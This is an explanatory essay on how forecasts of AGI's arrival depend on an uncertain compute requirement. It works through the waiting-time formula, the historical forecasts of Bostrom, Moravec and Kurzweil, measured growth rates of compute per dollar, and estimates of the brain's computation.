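# How AGI forecasts depend on an unknown hardware requirement

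## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all cognitive work about as well as a skilled human. Forecasters have tried to predict when it will arrive by polling experts, running prediction markets and extending trends in what AI systems can do. Another approach is to estimate how much computing power, or "compute", AGI requires and project when that much will be available. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call these forecasts compute-centric models in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND.

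The approach is older than the present AI industry. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated the processing power of the human brain and projected the growth in computer speed to find when computers would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) did much the same in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. Sarma and colleagues consider the most influential version to be Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which she wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. TAI differs from AGI, although forecasters often use the same model for both.

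In its simplest form the argument needs three numbers. Suppose that AGI takes a million units of computation, that the largest computer in 2026 supplies a thousand, and that the supply doubles every year. After ten doublings the supply stands at just over a million, so AGI arrives around 2036. All three numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic works for any others. Written out as premises, the reasoning runs:

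1. Some amount of computation is enough for AGI.
2. Forecasters can estimate the size of that amount.
3. Available compute grows at a known rate.
4. AGI follows soon after the amount becomes available.

Therefore AGI arrives around a certain date.

The amount in premises 1 and 2 is the compute requirement, or simply the requirement.

Premise 1 is stronger than it looks, because it implies that more computation could replace any idea still needed for AGI. Tom Davidson adopts the premise explicitly in a 2023 report for Coefficient Giving. He assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, provided that experts at the time had two to five years to experiment with that much compute and design a training run. His AGI could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks, which is a little stricter than "nearly all". So "soon" in premise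 4 can mean several years even to someone who accepts the argument.

Premise 2 is the most difficult, because nobody has built an AGI whose hardware requirement could be measured. Forecasters instead take the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and estimate how much computation went into producing the brain. The estimates in Cotra's report alone differ by a factor of about ten trillion. In the invented example, raising the requirement only a thousandfold, from a million units to a billion, would move the date from 2036 to 2046.

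Premise 3 has better evidence, since people can count chips and dollars, but that evidence is about the past. Bostrom used doubling times of 12 and 18 months and doubted that the trend had much predictive power beyond the next fifteen years.

The question matters for planning because a government that expects AGI in four years has to prepare much faster than one that expects it in thirty. Sarma and colleagues describe wargames held in 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied greatly with the lead time they believed they had. If the date depends on an unknown requirement, a plan has to work for a wide range of dates.

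### Units and terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two real numbers. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures the speed of computation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith puts the V100, a processor that then cost about $10,000, at roughly 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) FLOP/s. In a day at full speed, it performs a little under 10¹⁹ FLOP.

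Forecasters count FLOP partly because computation has a standard unit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, points out in a 2022 guide to Cotra's report that the other main ingredients of AI progress, data and algorithms, do not.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The gap in a forecast is the number of orders of magnitude between the compute available now and the compute required for AGI. If a thousand units are available and a million are required, the gap is three orders of magnitude.

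Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. Savings that earn 7% a year double in about ten years and quadruple in about twenty. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, enough to close a gap of three orders of magnitude, which is why closing the gap took ten years in the example. For compute, the quantity that doubles may be the amount a dollar buys or the total a project can obtain. The total can grow faster if projects also spend more.

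Running compute is the number of operations per second needed to operate a finished system. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system by machine learning. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 essay for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. A speech-recognition system, for example, receives a recording, guesses the words, receives the right answer, and adjusts. After millions of rounds, it transcribes reliably. Every round involves running the system, so training takes far more computation than a single use.

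Carlsmith reports that ResNet-152, a program that recognises what is in a picture, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. On a V100 at full speed, classifying an image takes a ten-thousandth of a second and training takes about 28 hours.

### What a requirement has to specify

In the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson reports a median estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP for the AGI requirement. Others can check or dispute this estimate only because he specifies that it refers to training compute, assumes 2020 algorithms, and applies to a system that can do all cognitive tasks. A complete requirement must specify these three terms and also how much money a developer may spend, which is needed to forecast a date.

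**What the system must do.** Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* calls the usual phrase, a system that can do or learn "everything that a human can do", vague. Sarma and colleagues list definitions that range from doing most economically valuable work at human level to matching the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that, as a proxy for transformative AI, she asks what it would cost to train one model that would bring about the transformation if people deployed many copies of it everywhere. This leaves aside questions such as whether the model has feelings.

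The computation needed for training depends on the task, because harder tasks can take longer to attempt. Karnofsky compares a million tries at a task that takes a second with a million tries at one that takes an hour. If computation grows in proportion to time, the hour-long task takes 3,600 times as much computation to learn. He adds that a long task may break down into short ones. A system that has learned to write the next good sentence might produce a whole essay by repeating that step, without needing a million practice essays.

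A hardware requirement depends on which year's algorithms it assumes, because better methods get the same result from fewer operations. In the text that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson gives the example that one FLOP used with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten used with 2020 software. A requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms would then be equivalent to one of 10³⁵ FLOP with 2025 algorithms. The true difference may be larger. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts algorithmic progress at 200% a year, whereas Cotra's and Davidson's models assumed about 30%. Over five years, the assumed rate multiplies what a FLOP can achieve by about four, and the reported rate by about 240. Readers who compare two published requirements without checking the year of the algorithms can mistake agreement for disagreement, or the reverse.

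The assumed budget for a computer doesn't change how many operations are required, but it does change when the hardware counts as available. Bostrom used Moravec's low estimate of the brain's processing power and calculated that the best experimental supercomputers would reach it between 2004 and 2008. He allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers had machines of that capacity. Moravec's own essay predicted that the hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. Since the two agreed about the brain, most of the difference between their dates comes from the price of the computer.

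Of the terms that define a hardware requirement, whether the system is to be run or trained changes the figure most. Cotra considers a hypothetical transformative model that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a human does in a second. Her median estimates of the compute needed to train this model with 2020 algorithms range from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the kind of task it has to learn from.

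Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s by Carlsmith's figures. By Cotra's estimates, it could run about forty copies of the trained model at human speed, but training the model would take it roughly 800,000 years at the low end of her range. These estimates imply that the world had enough compute in 2020 to run such a system but not to train one.

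The forecasts of the 1990s compared computers with the compute needed to run a brain. Carlsmith describes a basic objection to predicting AI's arrival from hardware alone, which is that the right software may be very hard to create. Machine learning lets a forecaster estimate that difficulty at least roughly, because training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. This is the main reason Cotra and Davidson centre their forecasts on training compute.

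### Sufficient, necessary, affordable

A sentence such as "AGI needs 10³⁰ FLOP" can express three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. It may mean that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough, or that no smaller amount would be. People also take it to mean that AGI will come once somebody can pay for 10³⁰ FLOP.

Premise 1 is a claim about sufficiency only. Carlsmith observes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than to show that it is strictly required. If the brain manages with a certain amount, then that amount can be enough, given the right software. Showing that it is required would mean ruling out every design that manages with less, which the brain's example cannot do. Carlsmith does not claim to have found the minimum.

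If a million units are sufficient for AGI but perhaps not necessary, 2036 in the invented example is a latest date, provided that premise 4 also holds, because somebody may first find a way that needs fewer units. Epoch AI reads Cotra's question similarly. It considers training one giant model an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so it treats the year when this becomes possible as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI by any route. If a million units are necessary but not sufficient, 2036 is an earliest date. Only someone who believes that a million units are both necessary and sufficient, and who also accepts premise 4, has grounds for saying "around 2036".

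Whether a given number of FLOP is enough also depends on other conditions. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and the speed of moving data keep up with arithmetic, and in practice they may not. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the connections, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Karnofsky adds that a developer has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which may prove prohibitively difficult. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* notes that forecasters using Cotra's model can even assign some probability to no amount of compute being enough with the ideas of 2020.

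Whether a training run is affordable depends on its price and the developer's budget. Karnofsky estimated in 2021 that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. One could accept that such a training run would produce transformative AI and still expect nobody to attempt it for decades. In the projections he summarises, AI developers eventually become able to spend $1 trillion or more on a model. Since $1 trillion is only a millionth of the 2021 price, cheaper hardware and better software have to make up most of the difference. The forecast date is the year when the falling price meets the rising budget. Cotra caps the budget at 1% of the yearly output of the world's largest economy, based on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

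## How a requirement and a doubling time give a date

Suppose again that a thousand units of computation are available in 2026, that AGI requires a million, and that the supply doubles every year. To get a date from such numbers, a forecaster counts the doublings that separate the supply from the requirement. Call the compute available now C, the requirement R and the doubling time D. After one doubling time the supply is 2C, after two it is 4C, and after n it is C × 2ⁿ. The supply meets the requirement when C × 2ⁿ equals R, which happens when 2ⁿ equals R/C. The n that solves this equation is the base-2 logarithm of R/C, or log₂(R/C) for short. Each doubling takes a time D, so

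waiting time = D × log₂(R/C)

In the example, R/C is 1,000, and its base-2 logarithm is 9.97. With a doubling time of one year, the wait is just under ten years.

R and C have to measure the same kind of compute, either for running the system or for training it, and D has to be the doubling time of that kind. The formula also assumes that D stays constant, so the date it gives is too early if growth slows.

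### What an error costs

If AGI needs ten times as much compute as the forecaster assumed, the wait grows by 3.32 doubling times (the base-2 logarithm of 10), however large the original gap between required and available compute. That is 3.3 years with a doubling time of 12 months, 5 years with 18 months and 8.3 years with 30 months. If the assumed requirement is ten times too high, the forecast is too late by the same amount. A tenfold error in the estimate of compute available now also shifts the date by this much.

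An error in the doubling time accumulates with every doubling, so it shifts the forecast date more when the requirement is further away. If each doubling takes six months longer than expected, the delay is five years when ten doublings remain and twenty years when forty remain.

An order of magnitude takes 3.32 doublings, so the waiting time is also 3.32 × the doubling time D × the gap in orders of magnitude. This form makes errors in the requirement and the doubling time easy to compare. If the gap is three orders of magnitude, raising the requirement tenfold lengthens the wait by a third, as does a doubling time one third longer than assumed. If the gap is twelve, the same tenfold increase lengthens the wait by only a twelfth, as does a doubling time about 8% longer than assumed.

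The two errors also compound. In the example, a requirement a thousand times higher moves the date from 2036 to 2046, and a doubling time of two and a half years instead of one would, by itself, move it from 2036 to 2051. Both errors together move it to 2076, a delay of forty years, which is more than the separate delays of ten and fifteen years added together.

### Bostrom's four dates

The first version of Bostrom's essay, written in 1997, contains every number the formula needs. The fastest supercomputer that December performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. He took the running compute of a human brain to be between 10¹⁴ operations per second, which Moravec had extrapolated from the retina, and 10¹⁷, which came from a count of the signals passing between neurons. He used a doubling time of 18 months from Moore's law (the observation that chips improve exponentially) and one of 12 months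 from the most recent data at the time.

| Requirement (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Wait from December 1997 | Date by the formula | Bostrom's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.06 | 12 months | 6.1 years | 2004 | 2004 |
| 10¹⁴ | 6.06 | 18 months | 9.1 years | 2007 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.02 | 12 months | 16.0 years | 2014 | 2015 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.02 | 18 months | 24.0 years | 2022 | 2024 |

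Bostrom does not show how he calculated his dates. If he counted only whole doublings (seven for the low figure and seventeen for the high one), he would have got the end of 2004, mid-2008, the end of 2014 and mid-2023, which are close to the dates he printed. The discrepancy is at most two years, which is small for a forecast whose dates span twenty.

Raising the requirement from the low figure to the high one, a factor of a thousand, adds ten years at the faster growth rate and fifteen at the slower. Switching from the faster growth rate to the slower adds only three years for the low requirement, but eight for the high one. Bostrom writes in a note that another order of magnitude on the high figure would "merely add three to five years", which matches what the formula gives for his two doubling times.

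Bostrom was uncertain about future growth because the rate had changed in the past. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Bostrom wrote that the doubling time had returned to about one year by the late 1990s. Forecasters therefore had to choose which period's growth rate to project forward.

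Doubling the budget for a computer makes a given speed available one doubling time sooner, here 12 to 18 months. The US government, for example, had ordered a machine twice as fast as the 1997 record holder, at a cost of $94 million, for work on its nuclear weapons. Bostrom concluded that even massive extra funding would make little difference in the short term. Smaller budgets cause delay, and he allowed for AI researchers using machines up to ten years behind the best in the world. At his growth rates, a ten-year lag would make those machines between 100 and 1,000 times slower than the best.

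The hardware forecast proved accurate. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The record had risen about 170-fold in a little under eight years, a doubling every 12 to 13 months. Fugaku had passed his high figure by 2020, also within the range he gave. Human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware, and Bostrom had not claimed that it would. He treated software as a separate problem, and in 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. Even an accurate hardware date gives a date for AGI only with premise 4, that AGI follows soon after the hardware.

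The same postscript also shows how an estimated requirement can rise as hardware improves. A new project, Blue Brain, aimed to simulate brain tissue in much finer detail, and at that level a whole brain would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, two hundred times Bostrom's high figure. Blue Gene/L was 16.2 doublings short of this, slightly more than the 16.0 doublings that had separated the 1997 record holder from the old high figure. For someone who had switched to the new figure, the date was therefore no closer after eight years of very fast growth in computer speed.

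### Kurzweil's reply to his critics

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast for cheap computers. In a discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein objected that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil supposed. Kurzweil answered that this would hardly matter. He said that being wrong by a factor of a thousand would delay the date by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six.

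A thousandfold increase takes about 10 doublings, a millionfold increase about 20 and a billionfold increase about 30. Kurzweil's figures therefore imply a doubling roughly every ten or eleven months for decades. At the 12-month doubling time he saw at the time, the delays would be about 10, 20 and 30 years. His delays are shorter because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

One of his two reasons was the record of past machines. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

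The other reason was a small mathematical model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumed that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing computing power. These two assumptions produce ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. He then added that spending on computation also grows exponentially and speeds up the learning. This makes the growth rate increase exponentially too, a pattern he called double exponential.

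To match the twentieth-century data he used the formula

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y. The number 3.4 means that the growth rate rises 3.4-fold each century. The doubling time implied by the formula is about 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2046.

The appendix sets the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. With this value, the formula gives late 2022 as the date when $1,000 buys the capacity of one brain, while Kurzweil gives 2023. For one cent to buy that capacity, $1,000 must buy 10²¹ calculations per second. The formula gives late 2036 for this, and Kurzweil gives 2037. He counts the whole human race as ten billion brains, and the formula gives 2048 or 2049 as the date when $1,000 buys that much capacity, while he gives 2049.

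If the brain needs a thousand times more than 10¹⁶, the formula delays the first of these dates by 8.6 years. A millionfold error delays it by 16.4 years and a billionfold error by 23.5. The first two delays agree with his spoken reply to within a year, and the third is shorter than the one he gave. The thousandfold case was a real possibility in his own work, because the appendix also gives 10¹⁹ calculations per second for a simulation that reproduces the important details of every neuron and connection. On his curve, that figure moves the date only from 2023 to about 2031.

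When growth is this fast, a badly justified threshold can seem to matter little. Kurzweil placed the "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his reasoning. He expected each year's new computers to match the combined intelligence of all living humans in the early 2030s, and to exceed it by a factor of a billion by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the transformation should wait for the factor of a billion. Waiting for it delays the date by about 15 years in Kurzweil's forecast, but would delay it by 75 years if the doubling time were a steady two and a half years.

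### How fast the supply has grown

Kurzweil's reply therefore depends on whether computing power per dollar kept accelerating. The economist William Nordhaus measured the same history independently in *The Progress of Computing* (2001). He found that performance grew by an average of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001, doubling about every 19 months. Over the whole century, he found that performance improved by a factor of between one and five trillion, whereas Kurzweil's formula implies a factor of about 250 trillion. Some of the difference may come from how the two measured performance.

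Later data are further from the formula. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* covers 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on) released between 2006 and 2021. Over that period, the FLOP/s that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the GPUs typically used in machine learning research and 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs of each period. By Carlsmith's figures for the V100, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020. Kurzweil's formula gives roughly a hundred times as much for that year and reaches 10¹³ in 2013. His "calculations" are not exactly FLOP, but the difference is unlikely to explain a factor of a hundred.

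Growth has been faster recently. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the performance AI chip buyers get per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. But it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. A doubling time measured over so few years depends heavily on whether the period includes such a jump.

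The figures below are the delays, in years, if the requirement turns out to be a thousand, a million or a billion times higher than the forecaster assumed.

| Growth of computing power per dollar | Thousand | Million | Billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's reply in 2000 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Kurzweil's formula, starting from 2023 | 9 | 16 | 24 |
| Steady doubling every 12 months | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Steady doubling every 19 months (Nordhaus, 1940–2001) | 16 | 32 | 47 |
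| Steady doubling every 1.7 years (Epoch AI, since 2023) | 17 | 34 | 51 |
| Steady doubling every 2.5 years (Epoch AI, 2006–2021) | 25 | 50 | 75 |

None of the measured rates supports Kurzweil's reply to Rothstein. At the 2006–2021 rate, underestimating the hardware requirement by a factor of a billion delays the date by 75 years, almost three times the delay Kurzweil gave.

Sarma and colleagues take the opposite view from his. They write that in compute-centric models "parameter sensitivity is extreme", and that modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can shift the predictions by decades. They say language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. They give no calculation for the claim about sensitivity, but the waiting-time formula can be used to test it. If the doubling time is 2.5 years, a requirement 256 times higher delays the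 date by eight doublings, or two decades. That change is modest compared with the range of estimates in Cotra's report, which differ by a factor of ten trillion. If the doubling time is 12 months, the same delay takes a requirement about a million times higher.

So Kurzweil can be right for one growth rate, and Sarma and colleagues for another. They also differ over what counts as a long time. Twenty-six years is "only" a quarter of a century to someone describing the whole history of computing, but for a government it is the difference between having four years to prepare and having thirty.

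The comparison changes again if the forecaster counts the total compute that a project obtains, because spending can grow too. The total's growth rate, in doublings per year, is the sum of the rates for compute per dollar and spending. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, that is 0.4 doublings a year, and a budget that doubles annually adds one more. The total then grows by 1.4 doublings a year, which means it doubles about every eight and a half months.

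Spending can also shrink. Bostrom quotes Moravec's account of AI research between the 1960s and the 1980s, when laboratories went from $10 million supercomputers to $10,000 workstations. Their budgets fell about as fast as computing power per dollar rose, so for several decades researchers worked with roughly the same computing power, about a million instructions per second. A forecaster who applied Moore's law to their machines would have wrongly predicted steady progress towards any hardware requirement.

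Since 2010 budgets have moved the other way. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of the leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year, doubling every five or six months. At that pace a billionfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only 12 to 15 years, less than Kurzweil claimed, but developers would have to keep raising their spending throughout those years. If budgets level off, growth depends on chip improvements alone, and at the rates Epoch AI has measured the same error shifts the date by 51 to 75 years.

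## Estimates of the computation a human brain performs

The delays in the previous section depend on how wrong an estimated hardware requirement can be. Estimates of the brain's running compute could be very wrong, since the figures in Carlsmith's survey of the literature range from 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. Researchers mainly make these estimates by scaling up from a part of the brain whose function they understand, or by counting the signals that pass between brain cells.

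### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It turns an image into signals about edges and movement, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that do similar work. Comparing the two let him express a piece of brain in computer instructions. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, an extract from his book *Robot*, calculates as follows:

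1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying signals about edges or movement in one patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

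The last step depends on whether "large" refers to volume or number of neurons (nerve cells). By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by number of neurons would multiply 1,000 MIPS by only 1,000 and give 10¹² instructions per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a short history of his own forecasts, Moravec (2004) explains that he chose volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Larger neurons may well compute more, but not necessarily in proportion to their volume.

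Converting between instructions and FLOPs adds some uncertainty. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, compared the two measures across past computers and found that the ratio between them varied at least a hundredfold.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. The specialised chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of a thirtieth, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were evenly matched. But Moravec gives no measurement of that efficiency, and a third or a three-hundredth would be about as easy to believe, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

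Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of 100 billion neurons. He accepts that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of a group of a thousand neurons without modelling individual cells.

Carlsmith gives this method less weight than counting signals, because the rest of the brain may work differently from the retina and a robot vision program may do only part of the retina's job. Some neural networks that predict the firing of individual retinal cells use 10⁷ FLOP/s or more per cell, whereas Moravec's figures imply 1,000 instructions a second per optic nerve fibre. But Carlsmith considers those networks even weaker evidence. Other comparisons of function give estimates closer to Moravec's. In 2019 Eric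 Drexler compared the brain with trained networks for image recognition, speech and translation, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's capacity.

### Counting the signals between neurons

A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its output fibre. At junctions called synapses, the spike releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The second method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second and by the computation needed for each spike.

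Carlsmith starts with about 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. He estimates that each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second across the brain. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The number of synapses accounts for one of the four orders of magnitude in this range, the firing rate for another, and the FLOP per spike for the other two.

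Earlier estimates were often based on each neuron firing around 100 spikes per second. Neurons can fire that fast, but the brain does not have enough energy for all of them to do so. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can average only about 0.16 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Bostrom's high figure of 10¹⁷ is based on 100 spikes per second, so using Carlsmith's firing rates would reduce it to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, close to the figure from the retina.

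The low value of one FLOP per spike comes from a simple model in which a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A program can represent this with one addition. The effect actually builds up and fades over some milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for this, and Carlsmith's high value of 100 includes room for other complications. Kurzweil's high figure of 10¹⁹ is based on 1,000 calculations per spike, mainly for interactions between signals in the neuron's input branches.

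Carlsmith also assumes that a synapse requires no computation while no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, this would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, each requiring at least one FLOP. So the choice of programming method alone can add three or four orders of magnitude to the estimate.

### How much biology a program has to copy

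A program also has to work out when each neuron fires, and the computation this takes varies even more, depending on the neuron model. The simplest artificial neurons add up their inputs and apply one basic operation to the sum. Carlsmith calculates that running 100 billion of them, updated every hundredth of a second, takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons takes about 10¹⁵. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 10¹⁷, which Carlsmith thinks is probably more than necessary.

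The strongest evidence he discusses for a much higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues. In 2020 they trained a neural network to predict the behaviour of a detailed computer model of a single neuron from the cortex. The network needed seven layers, and running one for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the detailed model, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

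Carlsmith finds the result interesting but gives it limited weight because it came from a single unpublished study, a smaller network might do the same job, and modeling the brain may not require such precise predictions. The computation needed to predict a neuron also doesn't show how much useful computation the neuron performs, just as a hurricane may take a supercomputer to predict but can't be used as one.

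Several experts told Carlsmith that a neuron is unlikely to do very complex calculations because so little information goes in and out of it. He points out that a calculation with little input and output can still require a lot of computation. Finding the prime factors of one 800-bit number, for example, took about 900 years of processor time. But neurons do not appear to be doing anything of that kind, so he suspects the experts are right.

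Sandberg and Bostrom's report is about a more demanding goal, which they call whole brain emulation. It means scanning a particular brain and building software faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. This would not require understanding how the brain thinks, but the software would have to copy the brain's mechanism down to whatever level of detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom did not know which level that is, so they estimated the computation each level would require and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it.

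| What the software models | FLOP/s | Year, if prices follow ordinary computers | Year, if prices follow supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemicals involved in cell metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
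| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

These figures are rough. Carlsmith notes, for example, that the 10¹⁸ for individual neurons does not match the method used elsewhere in the table. That method would give 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, assuming 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP per connection at each step, and 1,000 steps a second.

Sandberg and Bostrom write that exact numbers are unnecessary because another order of magnitude adds only about five years. That is reasonable for a single order of magnitude, but the choice of level of detail can change the requirement by many. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, participants placed the necessary detail somewhere between individual spikes and cell metabolism. Those levels are seven orders of magnitude apart, which amounts to 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 on the trend for ordinary computers.

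The largest figures in the table are estimates of the computation needed to simulate the brain's chemistry on a digital computer, which can be far more than the computation the chemistry does for the brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Sandberg used it in 2016 to calculate that the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second, far fewer than the 10⁴³ FLOP/s needed to simulate its molecules. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computation than the energy limit suggests, although he does not consider the argument conclusive.

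AGI does not require copying the brain's mechanism, but a forecaster who leaves out some of the biology has to judge which parts are dispensable, and neuroscience offers little help. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

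Better measurements may not be enough either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor in which they could record and change every signal. They found interesting patterns, but these did not explain how the chip processes information.

### Carlsmith's judgement

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He thought there was a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. He relied mainly on an estimate based on counting spikes, partly because several of the experts found its range plausible. A separate AI Impacts estimate, based on the amount of communication within the brain, was 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith had not checked it.

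Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, warns that the science is far from settled. He suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates. The evidence is so thin that an expert's starting assumption can determine the estimate. Some experts assumed a simple model was enough unless evidence showed otherwise, while others assumed that all the biological detail matters until someone shows it doesn't.

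A V100 chip cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that price, the computation in this range would require chips costing about $1,000 for 10¹³ FLOP/s, $100,000 for 10¹⁵, $10 million for 10¹⁷ and $100 billion for 10²¹.

### How Moravec's forecasts changed

Moravec made such forecasts for more than twenty years, and his 2004 account shows how his estimated requirement and predicted date changed.

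| Time of forecast | Requirement (operations per second) | Machine expected to meet it | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, built in a project on the scale of Apollo | About 10 years later |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, given as much effort as the weapons laboratories received | About 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
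| Mid-1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec got the first figure by comparing the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. It was a million times what AI researchers' machines could do, and they saw it as "horribly pessimistic". His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs instead. Moravec got the later figures by estimating the retina's computation and scaling it up to the whole brain, by number of neurons in the mid-1980s and by volume in the mid-1990s.

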